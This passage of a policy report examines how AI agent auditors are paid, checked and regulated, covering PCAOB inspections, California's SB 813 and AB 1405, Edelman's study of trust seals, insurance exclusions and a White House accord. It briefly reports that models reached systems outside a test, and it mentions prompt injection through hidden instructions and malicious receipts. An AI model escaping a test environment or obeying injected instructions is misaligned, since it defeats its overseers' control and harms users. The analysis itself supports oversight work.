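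Rechecks only work if exposure hurts the auditor, so liability matters. If a contract limits the auditor's damages to its $60,000 fee and the firm has little reputation to lose, *pL* can't exceed $60,000 even when exposure is certain. Requiring auditors to carry insurance would help buyers recover larger sums from small firms. But if auditors had to pay for every wrong refund by an agent they had passed, many would refuse to audit agents. A narrower rule could make them liable for inventing a test result or ignoring their own evidence, but not for failures that a careful audit would also have missed.

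Random assignment removes most of the incentive to please a particular vendor, but it can assign an auditor who specializes in payroll software to examine a refund agent. The body that assigns auditors could draw only from firms with the right skills, as the researchers in Gujarat drew from certified ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. That would make sense in AI, since an auditor may need weeks to understand the vendor's tools and test environment.

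A common pool could be affordable if enough vendors joined. For example, 200 audits at $60,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which a 0.5% levy on sales would cover if the vendors had combined sales of $2.4 billion. The fee would need to vary with the number of tools and the money at risk, because an agent that drafts replies takes much less work to test than one that issues refunds. A purely voluntary pool would have trouble attracting the vendors that most need a strict auditor.

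Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the equipment that plants installed to reduce pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They describe these figures as far from definitive, and the benefits depend on how much harm the pollution did. A similar calculation for refund agents would need an estimate of the wrong payments and refusals that honest audits prevent, which nobody has measured.

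Brundage and colleagues favour looking closely at having insurers or regulators pay. Insurers would want accurate tests, except perhaps of wrongful refusals, which cost them almost nothing. Vendors could shop for an insurer with undemanding auditors, although that insurer would eventually pay more claims. State payment has a different weakness. Gujarat's High Court introduced outside audits in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Officials later didn't trust the audit reports, so they gave most of them only a formal review.

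Buyers could commission an audit without waiting for a regulator. If 100 shops contributed $600 each, they could fund a $60,000 audit of the refund agent, choose the auditor themselves and all receive the report. It would be hard to persuade the first shops to pay while others hope to read the report for free. A large retailer might gain enough to pay alone, but it would have little reason to share the findings with competitors. The vendor would also have to give the auditor access to its prompts and logs.

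Higher fees, rechecks and random assignment of auditors work best together. Duflo and colleagues expect that higher fees without rechecks would mostly enrich the auditors, who could keep the money or hand some of it back to the plants. Rechecks are less effective if the auditee still chooses the auditor, because leniency still helps auditors win business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the tests.

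Even unpaid auditors can depend on the company they examine for access to records, as METR depended on OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. A scheme that pays auditors from a pool should therefore also give them a right to the records they need. Otherwise, companies could reward lenient auditors with access instead of money.

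## Who checks the auditors

A shop that gets a clean report on a refund agent can't tell whether the auditor ran the tests, so somebody with access to the auditor's files has to check. In other fields, accreditation bodies assess certifiers, accounting firms review one another, and a public inspector examines the auditors of American listed companies.

| | Accreditation | Peer review | Public inspection |
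|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Firms that issue ISO certificates | Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports | Auditors of US public companies and brokerages |
| Who does it | An accreditation body such as UKAS or ANAB | Another accounting firm | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |
| Who pays | The certifier | The reviewed firm | Public companies and brokerages, through a levy |
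| What outsiders can read | Whether the accreditation is current, and what it covers | For many firms, an overall grade | A report on each inspected auditor of public companies, but only a combined annual report on brokerage audits |

### Accreditation

Before accrediting a certifier, assessors read its procedures, check its auditors' qualifications and go through past audit files. They also watch some of its auditors at work with a real client. An assessor in the room would notice if, for example, an auditor asked the refund agent's vendor whether anyone reviews wrongly refused claims and accepted a "yes" without asking for a record. The assessors return at intervals, and the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the certifier doesn't correct its faults.

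All certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Certifiers must give their auditors enough time for the audit and show that the auditors understand AI systems and their risks. Auditors need this knowledge because a security specialist could check a vendor's passwords and backups well without knowing why a model update calls for new tests.

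Assessors catch poor methods more easily than dishonest reports, because auditors know when an assessor is watching. Certifiers that can choose their accreditation body also have some room to look for a lenient one. American certifiers can choose among several, while a British certifier normally goes to UKAS, the only national body.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers only audits of management systems, so it doesn't apply to the attacks that AIUC runs on agents. A testing firm could seek accreditation as a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. The assessors would then need a sound test method to compare the firm's work with, and there is little agreement on one for agents.

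### Peer review

American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports go through a peer review about every three years. The reviewer looks at how the firm trains and supervises its staff, then reads the files of selected engagements, which must include SOC 2 work. In the file on the refund agent's vendor, the reviewer should find the list of 140 prompt changes, the 25 the auditor picked, and the evidence of approval for each. If the file holds only template text and a finished report, the firm should get a poor grade.

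Peer reviewers know the work well because they do it themselves, but they may be reluctant to condemn a colleague, and the reviewed firm usually chooses its reviewer. American auditors of public companies once relied on peer review too. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and found them adequate, a year before Andersen collapsed over its audits of Enron.

Peer review also starts late. A new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it joins the programme. By then, a firm that signed ten SOC 2 reports a week would have issued about 780.

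### What a public inspector finds

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, which no other US regulator with inspection powers has to do.

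Inspectors choose audits largely by risk and read the auditor's files. Their most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, is that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a note from the audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, points out that the company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors of AI audits could make the same finding if an auditor passed the refund agent after 200 tests when the criteria called for 1,000, even if the agent never made a mistake.

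The inspectors look at more than individual audits. The PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte has separate parts for other breaches of its rules, for independence and for quality control. Criticism of a firm's quality control stays confidential at first, but becomes public if the firm doesn't fix the problem to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. In September the PCAOB (2026) released further portions of two earlier reports for this reason.

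This table gives the share of inspected audits with deficiencies. The brokerage figures come from a separate programme, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Auditors | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All inspected auditors of public companies | 46% | 39% | – |
| Auditors of brokerages | – | More than 75% | 66% |

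The figures for all inspected firms come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and those for brokerages from Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the 2025 brokerage inspections covered 103 audits by 61 firms, and that weak testing of revenue was among the most common faults. Results also vary widely between large firms. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, but 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

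Because inspectors look for risky audits, these rates are probably higher than the rates for all audits. They are still high for a profession with licences, detailed standards and a century of practice. The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 examinations or audits of AI agents, so buyers have no such figures for them, and a shop can't use KPMG's 13% to judge the firm's AI work.

The Big Four's sudden improvement has raised doubts about their inspector, the PCAOB. If nothing had changed, a fall from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, according to an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The article suggests that the PCAOB may have become lenient towards the largest firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its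 budget and staff. The four firms' reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The article suggests that some firms may have got findings removed, but describes this as speculation because the law keeps discussions between the firms and the PCAOB confidential.

*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's staff found continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. Either better audits or gentler inspections could produce that result. The inspectors do still find problems, and faulted a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. An outside team could settle the question by re-examining some of the Big Four's files from both years with the same method.

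Even a strict inspector checks only a sample of a firm's audits. If a firm audits 50 agents a year and an inspector picks five of those audits at random, a single bad audit has a 10% chance of being picked. If ten of the 50 are bad, the chance that the inspector picks at least one rises to 69%. Inspection is therefore much more likely to expose a firm that is often careless than to catch any particular bad audit.

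### California's SB 813

No public inspector examines AI auditors, but California has begun to regulate them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary.

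A June version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead leaves the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation, so buyers may have to wait past then for a designated IVO. An applicant must show its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. A designated IVO could lose its designation for misrepresenting something in an audit report, keeping poor records, having a conflict of interest that impairs its independence, or letting its own cybersecurity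 lapse.

In its criteria, the agency must consider whether the auditor is free of the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that make the payment, or its amount, depend on the results. The refund agent's vendor therefore couldn't offer $60,000 for a pass and $30,000 for a fail. It could still pay $60,000 either way and hire another auditor next year, so the auditor still has an incentive to keep the client happy. The agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect the auditor's judgement, so it could reduce this incentive, for example by limiting how much of an IVO's income may come from one client.

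Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and lists changes in its governance, its funding and the information in its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require the report to include the number of audits or the share that were failed. A lenient auditor could therefore meet these requirements every year without revealing that it had never failed anyone.

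SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, whereas Illinois requires leading developers to have annual audits. A company also can't be held liable under SB 813 merely for failing to follow a standard. The law helps an audited company mainly when someone sues over harm from an AI system. An audit under a standard the agency has identified is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A vendor could use its audit to argue that it had taken reasonable care with its refund agent. The shop suing it could reply that the auditor never tested return deadlines, and the court would weigh both arguments.

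### AB 1405's register of auditors

AB 1405 requires auditors to register. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Earlier drafts set both dates in 2027.

An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with California law. A firm that audits whether the vendor's controls satisfy California's privacy law would probably have to register, but a laboratory that measures how often the refund agent overpays, purely for a shop's information, probably would not. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which supported both bills, describes the ban as covering AI audits in general, which is broader than the enacted definition.

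A registered auditor must name the standards it uses and give a basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Its report must cover the scope, the results and the evidence for them. It must also list anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. For example, an auditor who never saw how the model's developer tests updates would have to disclose that if it mattered to the audit. The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years, but it doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the auditee.

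Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the auditee. An individual auditor may not seek a job with the auditee during the audit. Anyone who worked for the auditee in the past 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit may not take part. AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it tests their agents. If it did a covered audit, the rule against self-review could apply, depending on whether its advice amounted to designing the control.

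The agency may investigate an auditor when somebody reports misconduct, but the law doesn't create routine inspections. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. This system depends on people noticing bad audits. Buyers rarely can, but the auditor's own employees are better placed to, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report violations.

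Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. An accounting firm that audits the refund agent's vendor would therefore remain mainly under its existing supervision.

### Virginia and Britain

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April only commissions a study. Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored SB 813, reports that it passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.

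The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, how well current methods evaluate safeguards, and what a system of verification organisations would cost. If the commission recommends such a system, it must also examine whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027, but the act doesn't commit legislators to one.

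In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying audit processes, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It judged some of these steps too early because the standards and the profession were still immature. It proposed to bring professional bodies and other organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics first, then a description of the skills auditors need and guidance on the information they should receive. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. These plans could help make registration possible, but none of them would let a buyer get a careless auditor removed from a professional register.

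### Whether standards should come first

At a July 2025 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, premature and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). In a letter, the Chamber and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

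*SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes this letter but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if the obstacle is the lack of a framework for who may audit and under what rules, the legislature should build one. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, argued that the two bills would do this, and that an expert body could update standards faster than legislators could amend a statute. The committee's earlier analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), says that developers' tests of their own systems are just as unregulated, and predicts that audit methods will improve as audits become more common.

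The Chamber's objection is stronger when applied to auditors' competence than to their honesty. The agency needs a technical standard to judge whether 4,000 attacks are enough to test an agent that pays refunds, but not to find out whether an auditor recently worked for the vendor or destroyed its files. AB 1405 partly supports the objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Registered auditors must show their registration number in all advertising for covered audits. A buyer could easily take the number as proof of skill, although the state has to publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

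The timetable addresses part of the objection, because the SB 813 criteria are due a year before the ban on unregistered auditors. But those criteria determine who becomes an IVO, and an auditor can register without being one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, but she considers the two laws a first step in the right direction. If no technical standards exist by 2029, the registry will still help trace auditors and punish misconduct, but buyers will have to judge the quality of the tests themselves.

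### How many auditors there are

No one has defined what qualifies someone to audit AI agents, so the evidence on the supply of qualified auditors is indirect. The best count of a national market is the British figure of 524 assurance companies, but the government's 2024 market study classed only 84 of them as AI assurance specialists. The rest include consultancies, accounting firms and AI companies that offer assurance alongside other work. The count also doesn't show how many could attack a tool-using agent, as opposed to reviewing a company's policies.

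In 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told California legislators that there were too few resources for AI audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that many auditing firms already existed, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. It attributed much of this supply to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. That suggests demand can create auditors, but a firm that can audit a hiring tool may not be able to test a refund agent against prompt injection.

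The same few organisations keep appearing in the most demanding audits. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its team at Anthropic has only six people, as does Apollo Research's team at OpenAI. AIUC has approved several audit firms but runs the attacks on agents itself, so approving more firms doesn't increase the number of testers.

Demand for audits could quickly outrun supply. If two people need six weeks to audit one agent, a firm with ten auditors could do about 40 audits in a 48-week working year, and 2,000 agents would need 50 such firms. Quarterly retests and audits after each change of model would take more time. Automation could help, though METR's experience with AI agents that misread transcripts suggests that people would still have to check the results.

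Checking auditors takes the same skills as auditing. Accreditation bodies, peer reviewers and any future public inspectorate would need people who can tell a good agent test from a bad one, and audit firms and AI developers are already competing to hire them. An inspectorate that recruited from audit firms would also need rules to keep its staff from examining their former employers.

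## Why companies seek audits that no law requires

The refund agent's vendor could sell its product without an audit. If it spends $60,000 on one anyway, someone it depends on has probably asked for evidence. Without an audit, a large customer may refuse to sign a contract, an insurer may refuse to cover the vendor, or a marketplace may refuse to let the agent log in. A government may also press the vendor for a promise. The quality of the audit then depends largely on how closely the party that wanted it reads the result.

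### Buyers' purchasing terms

A retailer with 400 shops might require every vendor of AI agents to hold a current SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. If the contract is worth $300,000 a year, the vendor will pay for both. Smaller retailers benefit too, because the vendor can show them the same documents at almost no extra cost.

The wording of the requirement matters, because a retailer that asks only for "a SOC 2 report" may get one that covers only security and comes from the cheapest auditor. It could instead ask for a report that also covers processing integrity, identifies the agent's release and gives the number of failures.

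Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that who the auditor is, what expertise they have and what the audit covers influence which AI products executives buy. She heads Schellman, which sells such audits. DeepDelver describes customers who never opened a SOC 2 report, which suggests that these details did not affect their decisions. Neither account measures how many buyers now require an AI certificate, or how many would reject a weak one.

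### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to read an audit report, because they pay when an agent they cover fails. But in 2026 many have responded to AI by cutting coverage.

Much of the new wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policies for American insurers. (It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.) In January the office introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures people or damages their property. Insurers had asked for a way to deal with the new risk, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising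 from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

General liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses, such as a wrong refund. The shop or the vendor would instead seek cover under a cyber policy or an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. AI exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

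| Policy | A loss involving the refund agent | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | The agent tells a shopper's employer that she is a fraudster | The insurer may have added an AI exclusion |
| Errors and omissions | A mistake by the vendor makes the agent pay expired claims at 300 shops | AI exclusions are spreading |
| Cyber | Hidden instructions make the agent reveal customers' addresses | The wording may not mention AI, so the parties may dispute the claim |
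| Specialist AI policy | Whatever the policy names | AIUC and a few others sell cover, but most companies haven't bought any |

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August. The count doesn't show what share of businesses have lost cover. Rosanes also reports that no "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under filed terms) replaced the lost cover. State regulators approved more than 41% of the exclusion filings and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The same article warns that the definitions don't separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys. A shop that rents an AI agent to handle refunds could therefore lose cover as easily as the vendor that built it.

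*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI, so nobody knows how a dispute will end. Some of those policies may still pay. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says cyber or property insurance may cover a company's losses when a logistics platform's AI fails and interrupts the company's business. Fenwick, another law firm, compares this with early cyber insurance, when insurers first left the risk unmentioned, then excluded it, and later sold separate policies for it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

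There is no public evidence yet that auditing an agent lowers the insurance premium. AIUC instead links audits to insurance by having companies get its insurance through its certificate. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are covering it. Her start-up wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is roughly right, an insurer can learn little about an agent from a SOC 2 report that covers only security.

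A discount on the insurance premium may not be enough to pay for an audit. Suppose an insurer estimates that an unaudited agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, which makes the expected annual loss $20,000. If a $60,000 audit halves the risk, the insurer can take only about $10,000 off the premium. If the potential loss were $10 million, the discount could reach $100,000. Insurers are therefore more likely to create demand for audits of agents that control large sums, unless they refuse to cover any unaudited agent.

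### When careless companies seek certificates

Buyers and insurers both want a certificate that distinguishes careful vendors from careless ones. The certificate misleads them if careless vendors are more likely to obtain it, a problem known as adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this problem in the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

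Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular websites to see which held a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, or its competitor BBBOnLine. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, where he sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

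| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw its seal should have trusted the site less.

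Edelman checked whether the result came from TRUSTe's members running more complicated sites, which can fail more tests. When he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant. The favourable result for BBBOnLine is much less certain. Three of its 287 sites failed, compared with about seven expected if they had been average, and that difference could be luck. Among the complicated sites, the estimate for BBBOnLine was unfavourable, though that could also be chance.

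TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if this is true, Edelman measured the sites as they were after certification. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

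TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements about themselves, and earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it approved. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 on led it to require a member to change anything. BBBOnLine demanded more, including a satisfactory record of handling complaints, but it attracted few members and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

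Visitors should eventually have learned to ignore TRUSTe's seal, but Edelman suggests that some learned slowly, so the good reputation of the first members helped later, worse ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% above because it also includes less popular sites.) Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

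A certificate for AI agents could fail in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refund agents are unsafe. Their vendors need to reassure buyers, so 40% apply for a certificate, compared with 20% of the vendors of safe agents. The auditor passes 95% of the safe agents that apply. A lenient auditor also passes 80% of the unsafe ones, while a strict auditor passes 20%.

| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
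|---|---|---|
| Safe agents certified | 171 | 171 |
| Unsafe agents certified | 32 | 8 |
| Unsafe share of certified agents | 16% | 4% |
| Unsafe share of uncertified agents | 9% | 11% |

Unsafe agents are twice as likely as safe ones to apply, so a certificate is evidence of safety only if unsafe agents are less than half as likely as safe ones to pass. An auditor who reads only the vendor's own policies will struggle to tell the two apart that well. AIUC-1's simulated attacks should do better, at least on the risks the vendor has listed.

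Purchasing terms can reduce adverse selection. If every large retailer demanded the same certificate, nearly all vendors would apply, so careless ones would no longer be overrepresented among applicants. The certificate's value would then depend only on how well the auditor distinguished safe agents from unsafe ones. Researchers could check this with a comparison like Edelman's, sending the same malicious receipts to certified and uncertified agents.

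### Platforms that admit only certified agents

Suppose the shop also sells through an online marketplace and wants the refund agent to log in to its seller account. The marketplace may worry about fraud or overloaded servers, or it may prefer that shops use its own agent. If it admits only certified agents, the vendor has a strong reason to get a certificate. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that certification should also limit the marketplace's power to refuse an agent.

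The paper compares three rules for deciding which AI agents can operate on a marketplace. Under platform control, the marketplace can exclude any agent. Under user control, the account holder can use any agent. Under "certified delegation", the marketplace can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can refuse uncertified agents and suspend a certified one that breaks the rules.

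In one mathematical model, the user, the agent's maker and the platform all invest before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can shut the agent out afterwards, it can demand a larger share, so the other two invest less, a problem economists call hold-up. User control reduces hold-up, but the agent's maker then has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people.

Certification sets a ceiling on expected harm. If the agent's maker invests an amount *i*, the expected harm is

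*K* = *ρ*₀ / (1 + *ρ*₁*i*),

where *ρ*₀ is the harm with no investment and *ρ*₁ measures how quickly investment reduces it. With *ρ*₀ = 0.15 and *ρ*₁ = 2, the best ceiling in the model is 0.0305, and the maker has to invest 1.96 to get under it.

| Rule | Investment by the agent's maker | Expected harm | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 0.043 | 19.5% |
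| User control | 1.08 | 0.041 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 0.020 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. Certified delegation did best in 13 of the 14 variants they tried, but in the main version it beats both alternatives only if the ceiling is between 0.022 and 0.047, because a looser ceiling leaves too much risk and a stricter one costs too much to meet.

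The model probably overstates the benefit of certification. Almost all of the improvement comes from higher investment rather than reduced harm, because the model uses a single number for spending on both ability and safety. A vendor that pays for better logs therefore automatically gets a more capable agent. In reality, better logs don't make an agent better at reading receipts. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

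Access may also be too small a reward. The model divides the gains among the agent's maker, the user and the platform by Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. Certification then brings the maker one sixth of what it and the user could produce without the platform's cooperation, which is little if the platform is hard to work around. Even in the main version of the model, the best ceiling requires more investment than the maker would choose for access alone, so Zhang and Xu suggest adding subsidies or lower fees.

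They also show that certification would attract the better agents, the reverse of what Edelman found, if the gain from certifying rose with the maker's efficiency at meeting the standard. An audit that attacks the agent could meet this condition, since a vendor with a robust agent has less to repair. A questionnaire is less likely to, because it costs a careful vendor about as much as a careless one.

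A marketplace that certifies agents itself knows its systems best, but it could use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. A government certifier would have less reason to do that but might update its rules too slowly. When the platform competes with the agents' makers, Zhang and Xu consider independent certifiers under public oversight the most promising option. Until a legislature adopts a rule like theirs, a marketplace could require a certificate and still turn away an agent that has one.

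### The White House accord

Governments can also ask for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Its four commitments cover the companies' most advanced models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

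| Commitment | Purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
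| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord allows for later laws or regulations but creates no legal requirement, unlike the bills that would require outside evaluation.

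The companies had several reasons to sign the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Lawsuits are a growing risk too. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and audit evidence may help a defendant in court, as California's SB 813 expressly allows. Signing didn't commit the companies to one view of regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

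TRUSTe began in a similar way. Edelman notes that its founding companies preferred private certification to the privacy rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening to write. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of TRUSTe's founders, told the FTC that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

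The December deadlines make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But they set no end date for the audit, so a company could meet them by signing a contract on 31 December for a review of two weeks or two years. OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that the evaluators they already host are enough, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. The auditor's findings go to a board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them.

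The refund agent's vendor has made no commitments under the accord because it doesn't train frontier models. The risks listed in the accord are also very different from wrong refunds, so an auditor could follow it fully without checking whether the agent's refunds were correct.

### The audit firms' criticism

Desai welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, and independent checks on the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from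 undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman already holds accreditations that a new competitor would need time and money to obtain, and stricter entry requirements would help it charge more. Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the services she discusses. She also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, whose first authorised audit firm was Schellman.

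Even so, the gap Desai describes is real, as anyone can confirm by reading the four commitments. Her remedy is more debatable, because rules that favoured accounting credentials could exclude researchers such as METR's, who have found problems that few accountants would know how to look for. She partly accepts this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She also argues that an auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls, a concern that could apply to AIUC.

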